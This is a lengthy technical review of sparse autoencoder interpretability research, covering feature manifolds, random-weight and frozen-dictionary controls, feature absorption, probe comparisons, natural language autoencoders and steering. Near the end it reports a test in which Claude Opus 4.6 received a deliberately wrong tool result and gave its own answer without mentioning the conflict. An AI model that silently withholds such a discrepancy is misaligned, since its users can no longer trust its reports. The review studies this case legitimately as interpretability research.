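An SAE can lower its loss by replacing an "afternoon" latent with several latents for parts of the afternoon, although the model's concept has not changed. This looks like feature splitting. The new latents each respond to a real range of times, but the boundaries between them are arbitrary.

Two SAEs trained from different seeds could also cover the same subspace with latents rotated differently. In a plane, the usual matching test might miss this, because with four or more evenly spaced latents, every direction is within 45 degrees of one. That is a cosine similarity of at least 0.707, just above the 0.7 threshold. Fewer latents match in higher dimensions. Suppose a concept fills a six-dimensional subspace evenly, and each SAE covers it with 12 latents, two opposite ones per dimension.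 If one set is a random rotation of the other, only about half of the latents have a match. In ten dimensions, with 20 latents, about one in six does. Both SAEs would still have found the right subspace, much as Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents span similar subspaces in every run.

### How many latents does a curve use up?

Michaud and colleagues trained L1 SAEs on points from such a circle. SAEs with more latents (4, 8, then 24) tiled the circle more finely, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. On hollow spheres with more dimensions, adding latents still lowered the loss at 10,000 latents.

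When the strength of the feature also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the improvement stopped at about two latents per dimension. This is probably because a ReLU latent needs a fixed negative bias to fire only within a narrow arc. With a bias of 0.9 subtracted, a latent fires within 26 degrees of its direction at strength 1 and within 63 degrees at strength 2, but never fires at strength 0.5. Two opposite latents per dimension need no bias, so they work at every strength. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. A TopK SAE might still cover the feature with many narrow latents, because it selects latents by their relative activation, so doubling the strength need not change which ones fire.

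In Michaud and colleagues' theory, curved features take latents away from rare features when β is smaller than α. Here β is the rate at which extra latents reduce the error on a curved feature, and α sets how fast feature frequencies fall. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05. Michaud and colleagues estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents fire in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs. However, the slopes they measured, 0.57 to 0.74, correspond to 1 + α in their formula. That would make α negative, so curved features would not take latents from rare ones in these SAEs. Latent frequencies are a poor guide to feature frequencies anyway, because splitting and absorption distort them.

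Very fine tiling would also produce many nearly parallel latents. In some SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, Michaud and colleagues found 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they examined further, all of those neighbours had stopped firing, so the pairs were not tiling anything. This is decent evidence against extremely fine tiling in that layer. But the 0.97 threshold would miss even the circle with 24 latents, because neighbours there have a similarity of 0.966.

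### Days and months

The best-known example of a circle in a language model is its representation of the calendar. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as truly multidimensional, or irreducible, if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that vary independently or are never active together. A position on a map might split into latitude and longitude, which can vary independently. A set of directions for dog breeds would split because a dog has one breed at a time. A circle does not split in either way, because its horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one, and both coordinates are usually non-zero.

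Engels and colleagues searched for features that are not single directions by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions, then reconstructing activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, they found three whose reconstructions formed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, all in calendar order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on a combined measure of irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

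Engels and colleagues then gave models questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. To test whether the models used the circle, they moved an activation from one day's position on the circle to another's and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The plane from the SAE latents worked nearly as well as one fitted to labelled days.

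This is good evidence that the plane represents the day of the week in these models. But a model can also have a circle that it does not compute with. GPT-2 has the weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) also cites later work by Feucht and colleagues, which found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using that circle for the calculation.

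### Counting characters in a line

To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a model has to track how many characters are in the current line. If the limit is 50 characters and the line has 42, "tin" fits but "aluminum" does not, so the model should predict a line break if the next word is "aluminum". The model receives text as tokens of different lengths, so it has to compute the character count. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

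A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE whose latents can span several layers. In a crosscoder with 10 million latents, ten responded to the number of characters since the last line break. For example, one fired at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. The ranges were wider at higher counts, and two of the ten latents were usually active at once.

Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variance. The ten latents reproduced this curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction, as one would expect if each latent covers a stretch of it.

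The curve helps the model compare the count with the line width, which the model represents on a second curve. An attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention block, rotates the two curves relative to each other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head then responds strongly when the line is nearly full. Several heads use different offsets, and together they estimate the space left more precisely. If the count lay along a single direction, a linear map could only stretch or shift it, and the comparison would have no natural threshold.

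Removing the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on other tokens. In the "aluminum" example, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activation inside the subspace with the average for a different count, and this was enough to change whether the model broke the line. They also predicted that the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, would interfere with the counting heads. Inserting it disrupted the predicted line break, whereas most of 180 other two-character strings had only a moderate effect.

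These experiments show that the model uses the subspace, but the interventions changed the subspace as a whole, so they do not show that the model uses the ten latents as separate units.

Gurnee and colleagues found very similar tiles in dictionaries of three sizes, and called this way of dividing the curve "in some sense canonical". They suggest that the start of the line fixes the tiles' positions. A circle has no such starting point, so one would expect its tiles to differ between dictionaries. Gurnee and colleagues also found some splitting, with three latents covering roughly the same range of counts. One of the three was more active on long lines, and another was more active near the end of the line.

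In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar examined how two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B represent bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers. They found tiled curves where the model could compute the variable locally from a token's identity. Where the model had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

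### Several dictionaries for one shape

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an SAE can represent a curve. In capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the subspace containing the curve and fires for every value of the concept. The other two are forms of tiling: shattering, in which the latents have nearly separate ranges, and dilution, in which many latents have overlapping ranges and outnumber the dimensions of the subspace.

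One experiment used 48 artificial shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. TopK SAEs with 512 latents captured the shapes best when about four latents were active. With fewer active latents, the shapes shattered, and with more, they became diluted. The same concept can therefore look like a few general latents or many specific ones, depending on the number of active latents (L0) the experimenter chose.

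Bhalla and colleagues next trained five kinds of SAE on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and examined concepts such as age, temperature, colour and year. The SAEs could reproduce the shapes, but needed more latents than the subspaces had dimensions, which indicates dilution. To represent the year, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, each firing on one year in every ten, and others for the decade.

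They argue that instability between seeds is natural because several sets of latents can represent one shape equally well. When they compared the dictionaries of different SAEs, the decoder directions agreed only weakly, but the latents' responses to points on a given shape had a strongly consistent overall structure. This is consistent with their argument but doesn't prove it, because any two SAEs that reconstruct a shape accurately must preserve its geometry, which makes some of the agreement automatic. The comparison also mixed different kinds of SAE, so it does not show how much of the disagreement between seeds comes from manifolds.

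### Searching for groups and subspaces

After training, researchers can try to group the latents that belong to one concept. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their decoder directions. This should work when each latent covers a small part of the concept, because neighbouring latents then have nearly parallel directions. It may miss latents that together capture a subspace, because their directions can be perpendicular.

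Bhalla and colleagues tried grouping latents by when they fire. Their main method uses the Ising model from physics, which gives each latent a tendency to fire and each pair of latents a coupling. The coupling measures how one latent's firing changes the odds that the other fires, after accounting for the rest. Latents that jointly capture a subspace have positive couplings because they fire together. Latents that each cover a separate range of a concept have negative couplings, which also show that they belong together.

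Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure of how often latents fire together separated the three concepts most clearly, while the similarity of decoder directions failed to separate them. Without labels, the Ising method also found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a new group for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But nine latents are a very small test, and Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery "possible but unreliable". Grouping also cannot recover information that the SAE missed, because it only reorganises existing latents.

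A dictionary could instead use subspaces as its units from the start. Engels and colleagues propose a version of the superposition hypothesis in which an activation is a sum of low-dimensional parts,

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …,

where each V contains the axes of one subspace and each f is a short list of coordinates. A dictionary built on this idea could penalise the length of each f. On the circle, that length is 1 at every angle, so finer tiles would bring no saving. Rotating the axes would change the coordinates but not the subspace, so two training runs could agree on the unit even if they disagreed on the axes. The difficulty is choosing the number of dimensions, since a subspace that is too large could merge two concepts and one that is too small could cut a concept in half.

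Bilinear autoencoders are also designed to find manifolds directly (*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, 2026). But dropping the assumption that each concept is a single direction can make reconstruction worse. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiment, SpaDE, whose latents respond to distance from a learned point, explained about 62% of the variance, while nearly all the standard SAEs explained 84% to 89%.

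### A curve or a row of separate features?

Single directions may still be the right unit for most concepts. Being in French or about a lawsuit, for example, has no obvious order or cycle. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable multidimensional features, and did not know whether their method had missed others or few exist.

Even a perfect circle in a model's activations may consist of separate features. If neighbouring days of the week appear in similar contexts, the model may give them similar directions. The seven directions can then form a ring even if the points between them represent nothing.

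In tests mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days of the week, then moved activations around it in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. An earlier study had found smooth changes, but it moved activations at layer 28, which leaves few later layers to sharpen the differences.

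Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs whose activations fall between neighbouring days on the ring. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the ring represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this shift, but for clock times it was at most about 6 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas moving it the same distance in a direction outside the ring's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

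Sentences that were uncertain about the day did not fill the gaps between days either. When a sentence said that a flight usually left on Monday but sometimes on Tuesday, the activation mostly moved inwards along the line for one of those days. In ordinary web text, the days formed seven separate clusters after Gupta and colleagues subtracted the effect of the preceding words.

Together these results are strong evidence that weekdays are seven separate states, at least in this model. The steps in the output are the weakest evidence, because they come partly from the model's tendency to predict the names of days. Weekdays are discrete, so the result may not apply to continuous concepts such as colour or temperature.

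Similar tests could distinguish a curve from separate features in other cases:

| Test | If the model uses the whole curve | If the model uses separate features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | Activations fill the space between latents | Activations form clusters with gaps |
| Small moves along the curve in an early layer | Behaviour changes gradually everywhere | Behaviour changes in steps |
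| SAEs with new seeds or more latents | Tiles shift or become finer | Latents return to the same clusters |

Stability across dictionary sizes is not enough by itself to show that latents are separate features. The ten latents for the character count stay in place as the dictionary grows, but classifiers trained to read the count from the activations are typically off by about five characters, so neighbouring counts overlap instead of forming 150 distinct states. The attention heads also rotate the whole curve of counts with a single linear map. For this calculation, the subspace containing the curve is a better candidate for the unit the model uses than any of the ten latents, even though the latents are easy to describe.

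## Random controls and labelled concepts

People find SAE latents convincing mainly because they can describe what the latents respond to. A latent that fires on passages about kindness seems to represent a concept, and language models can now write and grade thousands of such descriptions. But a good grade means little unless we know what grade an SAE would get when there are no learned concepts to find. Researchers have checked this by training SAEs on untrained models and by preventing SAEs from learning properly. Others have started from concepts that are easy to verify, such as a word's first letter, and looked for cases where the matching latent fails to fire.

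### Grading a description

Having a language model predict how strongly a latent fires on each token, as Cunningham and colleagues did, takes a lot of compute, so newer methods use easier tasks. In a detection test, a language model uses a description of the latent to pick out the passages in which it fires. In a fuzzing test, some tokens in the passages are highlighted, and the model judges whether those are the tokens that activate the latent.

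Korznikov and colleagues used 100 passages per latent. Half activated the latent, and the other half were random passages that did not. The score was the share that GPT-4o-mini classified correctly, so guessing would score 0.5.

Random passages make this test rather easy. Suppose a latent activates on 1% of passages, and its description fits 3%, including all of that 1%. A judge who applies the description perfectly will accept all 50 activating passages and wrongly accept about one of the other 50, for a score of 99%. Yet in ordinary text, the latent doesn't activate on two out of three passages that fit the description, so a latent can score close to 100% while missing most instances of the concept it is named after.

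### Transformers with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. One version replaced every weight with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens when they enter the first layer. A third used the weights Pythia had before training.

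For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents and took the fuzzing test. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. The scores separated trained from random models less well as the models grew, which is a problem for anyone relying on them for large models. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer.

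Heap and colleagues also ran a trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that "river" entered as a different vector every time. The scores fell to about chance, which suggests why the other random models did so well. In those models, "river" has an arbitrary but fixed vector, which the residual stream carries through the layers. An SAE can learn a latent for that vector, and "fires on the word river" then accurately describes that latent. Heap and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but their toy examples show that random networks could plausibly preserve sparse structure in their input, or even add to it.

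They also measured how closely latents were tied to particular tokens. For each latent, they took the examples that activated it most, added up its activation on each distinct token, and computed the entropy of the resulting distribution. The entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one token, and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not show the same rise. The latents of trained and random models therefore differed in a way that the fuzzing score did not reflect.

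The latents from random models capture the token's identity, which the activations do contain. But the model did not learn to represent it and cannot make sensible predictions with it. A high score shows that a latent follows a pattern in the text that people can describe, but this pattern may come from the text alone. Agreement between seeds is a better test in this respect, since it collapsed when Gerasimov and colleagues randomised GPT-2.

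Random models also do worse when the concepts are less directly represented in the input. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess-playing models, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. A random network can pass along the identity of a word, which is already a discrete item in the text, but no single item in the input represents a knight fork, which depends on the positions of several pieces.

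### Dictionaries held near random directions

In the second kind of control, the language model is normal and the SAE is handicapped. Korznikov and colleagues, whose artificial data had shown that good reconstruction can hide poor recovery, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. They compared normal SAEs with these versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions keep their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE trains.
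- With a frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random, so training can adjust the thresholds and the decoder but not what each latent looks for.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. After every training step, any direction that has strayed further goes back to the limit.

The soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. The table gives results on three other tests. The L0 is 160 except where noted.

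| Test | Normal | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Detecting a labelled concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 (L0 of 225) | 0.65 (L0 of 225) |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 (L0 of 160 or more) | 0.63 |

The fully frozen versions did clearly worse in reconstruction and editing. In concept detection, the frozen decoder and the normal SAE both scored 0.70 at an L0 of 225.

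Soft-frozen directions are much less random than their name suggests. Training can move each one until its cosine similarity with its starting value falls to 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees. At that limit, the direction is 0.8 times its starting value plus 0.6 times a perpendicular unit vector, which can be any the training finds useful. A latent that starts out perpendicular to a feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, while the nearest direction in a purely random dictionary of this size would typically reach only 0.09. The soft-frozen SAE can thus learn a good deal about the model, although it can't get the directions exactly right.

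Its encoder also trains freely, and the interpretability score depends on when a latent fires, not on its decoder direction. The frozen encoder is the fairer control for this score. With it, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, while the mean for normal SAEs was 0.90. So the score falls when latents fire at random, but it can't detect decoder directions that are off by up to 37 degrees.

The other two tests let the experimenter search the dictionary. For concept detection, the experimenter uses labelled examples to choose a latent. With tens of thousands to choose from, some will correlate with the concept by chance. Causal editing uses the RAVEL test from SAEBench, which measures whether an edit can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with the city. Korznikov and colleagues train a mask that selects which latent values to copy from "Tokyo"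 to "Paris". A good mask can combine many mediocre latents, so the score partly reflects the mask and the size of the dictionary.

Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen design because they noticed that an SAE's loss levels off early in training, while its directions are still near their starting values. They suspect that normal SAEs also reduce their loss through small adjustments, without finding new directions. The experiments with different seeds suggest that this is not generally true. Suppose two latents start perpendicular to each other and to some feature, and both move towards it until they reach the 0.8 limit. Their similarity to each other is then only 0.36, about half the usual threshold for a match. Yet in GPT-2, a latent had a match in about 75% of other runs, so those latents had probably moved much further. The suspicion is more plausible for very large dictionaries,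 such as the ones on Llama 3 8B that shared only 30% of their latents.

Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs, which seems right. An SAE that found the model's exact features might score little better than a soft-frozen one, because scores on most of these tests improve little over the last 37 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues propose that anyone introducing a new kind of SAE should show that it substantially beats the frozen versions.

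### The latent that misses "short"

First letters make a good test because the labels are indisputable and models need them to spell. *A is for Absorption* uses prompts that give two words with their first letters and then ask for the first letter of a third. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the letter from the activation at the third word, then found the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's.

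In one SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6,510 seems to represent "starts with S". It has an F1 of 0.81 and fires on most words that begin with S. But it does not fire on "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and Gemma can spell it. Latent 1,085 fires on "short" instead. It also fires on "SHORT" and similar forms, and most people would describe it as a latent for that word.

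Latent 1,085 also carries some of the missing information. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the activation.

To check whether Gemma uses this part, the researchers set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the model's score for S fell relative to the other letters. Removing latent 1,085 had by far the largest effect, but the effect was no longer significant once they took the S direction out of that latent. Gemma therefore relies on the S direction for "short" as well, but the direction comes from a latent with a different name because the latent named after it does not activate. This is called feature absorption, and Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce it.

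Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for everything else about the word "short". Suppose s and w are perpendicular unit vectors that always have strength 1 when present. A word such as "sun" then gives the activation s (ignoring its other features), and "short" gives s + w. The table compares two dictionaries that reconstruct both words perfectly. In the absorbing dictionary, the second latent's direction is s + w scaled to length 1.

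| | Separate latents: s and w | Absorbing latents: s and s + w |
|---|---|---|
| "sun": active latents | 1 | 1 |
| "sun": L1 cost | 1 | 1 |
| "short": active latents | 2 | 1 |
| "short": L1 cost | 2 | 1.414 |

The absorbing dictionary is never worse and activates one fewer latent on each "short". A one-layer encoder can easily produce this pattern. If the first latent's encoder direction is s − w, the latent has activation 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short".

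Absorption works because the features form a hierarchy, in which "short" never occurs without "starts with S". If w sometimes occurred alone, the absorbing dictionary could reconstruct it only by giving the first latent a negative value, which SAEs do not allow. The researchers confirmed this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an L1 SAE recovered all four. They then made the second feature, present on 5% of inputs, occur only with the first, which was present on 25%. The SAE learned the absorbing solution for those two features and still recovered the other two. In the table's terms, absorption reduces the average number of active latents for the pair from 0.30 to 0.25 and the average L1 penalty from 0.30 to 0.27.

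Letting the strengths vary solved the problem of the blue squares, but it only partly helps here. If s has strength 1 and w has strength 0.6, the separate latents have an L1 penalty of 1.6. The absorbing latents can still reconstruct the activation perfectly, with the first at 0.4 and the second at 0.85, and their penalty is only 1.25. The general latent then fires too weakly rather than not at all. A penalty on the number of active latents would not favour absorption here, because both dictionaries need two active latents.

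Absorption does not worsen reconstruction, so explained variance cannot reveal it. The interpretability score is also unlikely to reveal it, because the test takes its activating passages from places where the latent fires, and the random passages will rarely include a word like "short".

The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B and their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. At a low L0, the first-letter latents were precise but missed many words, and raising L0 mostly exchanged those misses for firings on wrong words. This complicates Peng and colleagues' finding that the latent for "starts with a" returned when more latents could be active, because their figures show how often it fired on words beginning with "a" but not on other words.

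Ordinary feature splitting is less of a problem. In another of the public SAEs, one latent fires on words starting with a capital L and another on words starting with a small l. A classifier that uses both works much better than one that uses either alone, and anyone who looks at the two latents can see that they are split by case. But nothing about latent 6,510 indicates that "short" is missing. The same kind of gap would be dangerous in a latent used to monitor for deception.

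### SAE latents against plain probes

No SAE matched the linear probe on first letters, and researchers have found much the same with other concepts. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels looked for cases where SAEs should have an advantage, such as few labelled examples, wrong labels, one class much rarer than the other, or test data unlike the training data. Far fewer latents are active on any token than the residual stream has dimensions, so a classifier trained on latents should need less data to find the relevant inputs than one trained on the raw activation.

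The tests used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Across datasets and amounts of training data, SAE probes beat the ordinary methods 27% of the time, but logistic regression on the raw activations did better on average in each of the four situations. The SAE probes' wins would still be useful if one could predict them, but adding SAE probes to a combination of methods did not consistently improve results. SAEs also seemed promising for spotting badly labelled datasets and misleading correlations, but simple methods gave similar results.

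*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that current SAEs need other, more successful applications to justify further work on them, though future versions might be more useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar judgement in its 2025 post "Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research". *Sparse Coding*, a page in an online review of the field, lists that post among the critiques of SAEs and estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people still work full-time on this kind of research.

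*AxBench* is a benchmark for detecting concepts in text and for steering, which means intervening on a model to change its output. On Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, simple statistical methods applied to the activations detected concepts best. SAEs did worse than other methods on both tasks. But in 2026, a supervised procedure for choosing and labelling the latents brought SAEs close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters.

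The later result suggests that part of the original gap came from the choice of latents and their labels rather than from the dictionaries. An automatic description can be wrong, and a latent chosen because of a wrong description will fail because it doesn't suit the task. But the improvement relies on using labels to search a large dictionary, which gives up one advantage of SAEs, that they need no labels. The frozen dictionaries also did fairly well when labels guided the search. Running the same procedure on them would show how much of the improvement depends on learned directions.

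Labels can't explain all of the disagreement, because the SAE probes on Gemma 2 9B also used labels and still lost on average. The tasks also differ, since a classifier has to identify a concept correctly across a whole dataset, including awkward cases such as "short". A latent that misses some cases can still work for steering if its direction pushes the output the right way.

### When a better probe counts against a latent

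A probe can score higher than a latent even when the latent matches one of the model's features perfectly, so these comparisons do not show that the latents are not the model's concepts. Suppose a model represents two independent features, each present on 10% of texts, and people apply one label to any text that has either. The label covers 19% of texts. A latent that detects the first feature perfectly has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 10/19, for an F1 of 0.69. If the two features have perpendicular directions and both have strength 1, a probe that adds the readings along the two directions and applies a threshold of one half has an F1 of 1. The probe scores higher because it has learned the human category, which in this example is not a single feature in the model.

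A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the concept. A probe for "nurse", for example, may rely on gender if most nurses in its training data are women. Linear readouts can work even on networks with random weights, so a probe's high accuracy does not show that the model uses the information.

The inference is much stronger when evidence other than the probe's score connects the label to the model. In SynthSAEBench's artificial data, the labels were the true features by construction, so the probes' higher scores showed that the SAEs had missed something. With "short", the intervention showed that Gemma's answer depended on the S direction at a token where the S latent was inactive, so that latent can't be all that Gemma uses to represent an initial S.

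The comparisons on Gemma 2 9B used many categories that people had chosen and did not similarly test what the model uses. They are good evidence that someone who has labels and wants a detector should train a probe, but weak evidence about the model's own concepts. They become more useful if researchers examine the cases where the probe and the latent disagree. When the probe fires and the latent does not, a researcher can remove the probe's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

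If a latent performed as well as a probe, that would still not show that the model uses the labelled concept. The model might use a broader concept that coincides with the label in the test data, or the latent might be one of many that the search could have found by chance.

### Explanations in place of latents

Several laboratories have moved away from trying to decompose models completely. In December 2025, DeepMind's team said it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to pragmatic interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) defines this as working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measuring progress by experiment. By that standard, a decomposition has to be useful for some task, and even an accurate one could be less useful than a simpler tool.

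Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that needs no dictionary. The paper says that SAEs and related tools have taught the company a great deal, but that "they don't speak for themselves", because people still have to interpret their output. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces text instead. One copy of the language model receives an activation and writes a description of it, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

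*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for preferring text to SAE latents. An SAE can express an activation only as a weighted sum of items from a fixed vocabulary, and its latents can have unpredictable gaps in coverage, as with "short". A text description can mention anything, including combinations that have no latent.

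The NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance in activations from three Claude models. As with SAEs, a good reconstruction does not prove that the explanation describes what the model uses. The two copies already explained about 30 to 40% before reinforcement learning, when they had trained only on summaries of the text the model was reading, so some of the final score may come from conveying what the text was about. The descriptions also contain invented details at a substantial rate, such as the name of a king who does not appear in the text, although their general themes are more reliable.

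An NLA also does not divide an activation into units. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduces the explained variance only slightly, so the wording does not identify a single set of components. The method therefore does not require canonical units, and it cannot help to determine whether they exist.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still use SAE latents to check their descriptions. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's description suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each latent contributed to the output, supported this explanation, with a latent for "ends in 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92". More generally,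 the descriptions mostly agreed with the active latents, though the agreement was hard to measure because the descriptions were often more specific.

Anthropic has also continued to publish work on SAEs. A June 2026 note from its fellows programme, on turn-averaged SAEs, describes SAEs as a valuable tool. But according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, the company's interpretability team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has shifted substantially towards research likely to help with AI safety now or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models are doing at other levels of abstraction.

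## Interventions on latents

Researchers test whether a model uses a latent by changing the latent's value while the model is running and observing the effect on the output. Descriptions and labels can show when a latent fires, but not whether the model uses it. How much an intervention reveals depends on the size of the change and on what else changes with the latent.

### Ablation, steering and patching

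If we change one latent's value from z_i to v and keep the other latents and the SAE's error as they were, the activation x becomes

x′ = x + (v − z_i)·d_i,

where d_i is the latent's decoder direction. The three common interventions differ only in the choice of v:

- Ablation sets v to zero, which removes the latent's contribution.
- Steering sets v to a value that the experimenter chooses, usually a large one, or adds a fixed amount to the latent's current value.
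- Patching sets v to the value the latent has on a different prompt.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, keep the SAE's reconstruction error when they change latent values. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, decode the changed values and drop the error, so the model also loses whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. That loss could cause part of the intervention's effect.

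An intervention can support three claims of increasing strength:

- Pushing the activation along the latent's direction changes the output.
- The latent's natural variation (the values it takes on ordinary text) drives the output.
- Later layers read the variable that the latent represents, and not another variable that overlaps or correlates with it.

Only the last claim identifies the latent with something the model uses, but most steering experiments test only whether a push changes the output.

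### Steering with the wrong direction

A latent can steer a model even if its direction only partly overlaps the direction that later layers use. Suppose later layers read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with a direction g, and the model changes its answer when this reading exceeds 3. An SAE has a latent with direction d = 0.6g + 0.8u, where u is perpendicular to g and has no effect on later layers. The cosine similarity between d and g is 0.6, so a push of strength α along d raises the reading by 0.6α. The table shows how strong a push must be to raise the reading from 0 to 3, and how far that push moves the activation perpendicular to g.

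| Direction of the push | Cosine similarity with g | Strength needed | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true feature | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| The latent | 0.6 | 5 | 4 |
| A weakly related direction | 0.2 | 15 | 14.7 |
| A typical random direction in 2,304 dimensions | 0.021 | 144 | 144 |

Steering with the latent works if the push is two-thirds stronger than it would need to be with the true feature. In a real model, some of the movement away from the feature's direction would also affect later layers, which probably helps explain why strong steering often damages the text.

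Now suppose the latent's value never exceeds 2 on ordinary text. It then adds at most 1.2 to the reading, so it can't change the answer by itself, even though steering at 5 does. It can still affect the answer in combination with other latents. If the others contribute 2 and this latent adds 1.2, the reading is 3.2. Ablating the latent lowers the reading to 2 and changes the answer.

In that case the latent's natural variation affects the output, but later layers still read g and not d. One can check this by splitting the latent's contribution into a part along g and a part along u. Removing only the part along g changes the answer, and removing only the part along u has no effect. *A is for Absorption* tested the "short" latent in a similar way.

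Successful steering with a latent is weak evidence that the latent matches a variable the model uses. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents whose directions are similar to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well. If several latents can steer towards the same concept, we can't tell from their success which of them, if any, matches the model's variable.

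### From the Golden Gate Bridge to AxBench

In the best-known steering experiment, Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its maximum value, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the direction has a meaningful effect, but we can learn little about natural variation from a push that strong. In the example above, ten times the latent's maximum would raise the reading by 12, four times the amount needed.

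In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Samuel Marks and colleagues tried to find which latents a model relies on for a particular task. They estimated how much each latent contributed to the output and connected the important ones into a graph, which also included the SAEs' errors. They then removed latents that people judged irrelevant to the task, for example to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender. SAEBench's test of spurious correlation removal is based on this experiment.

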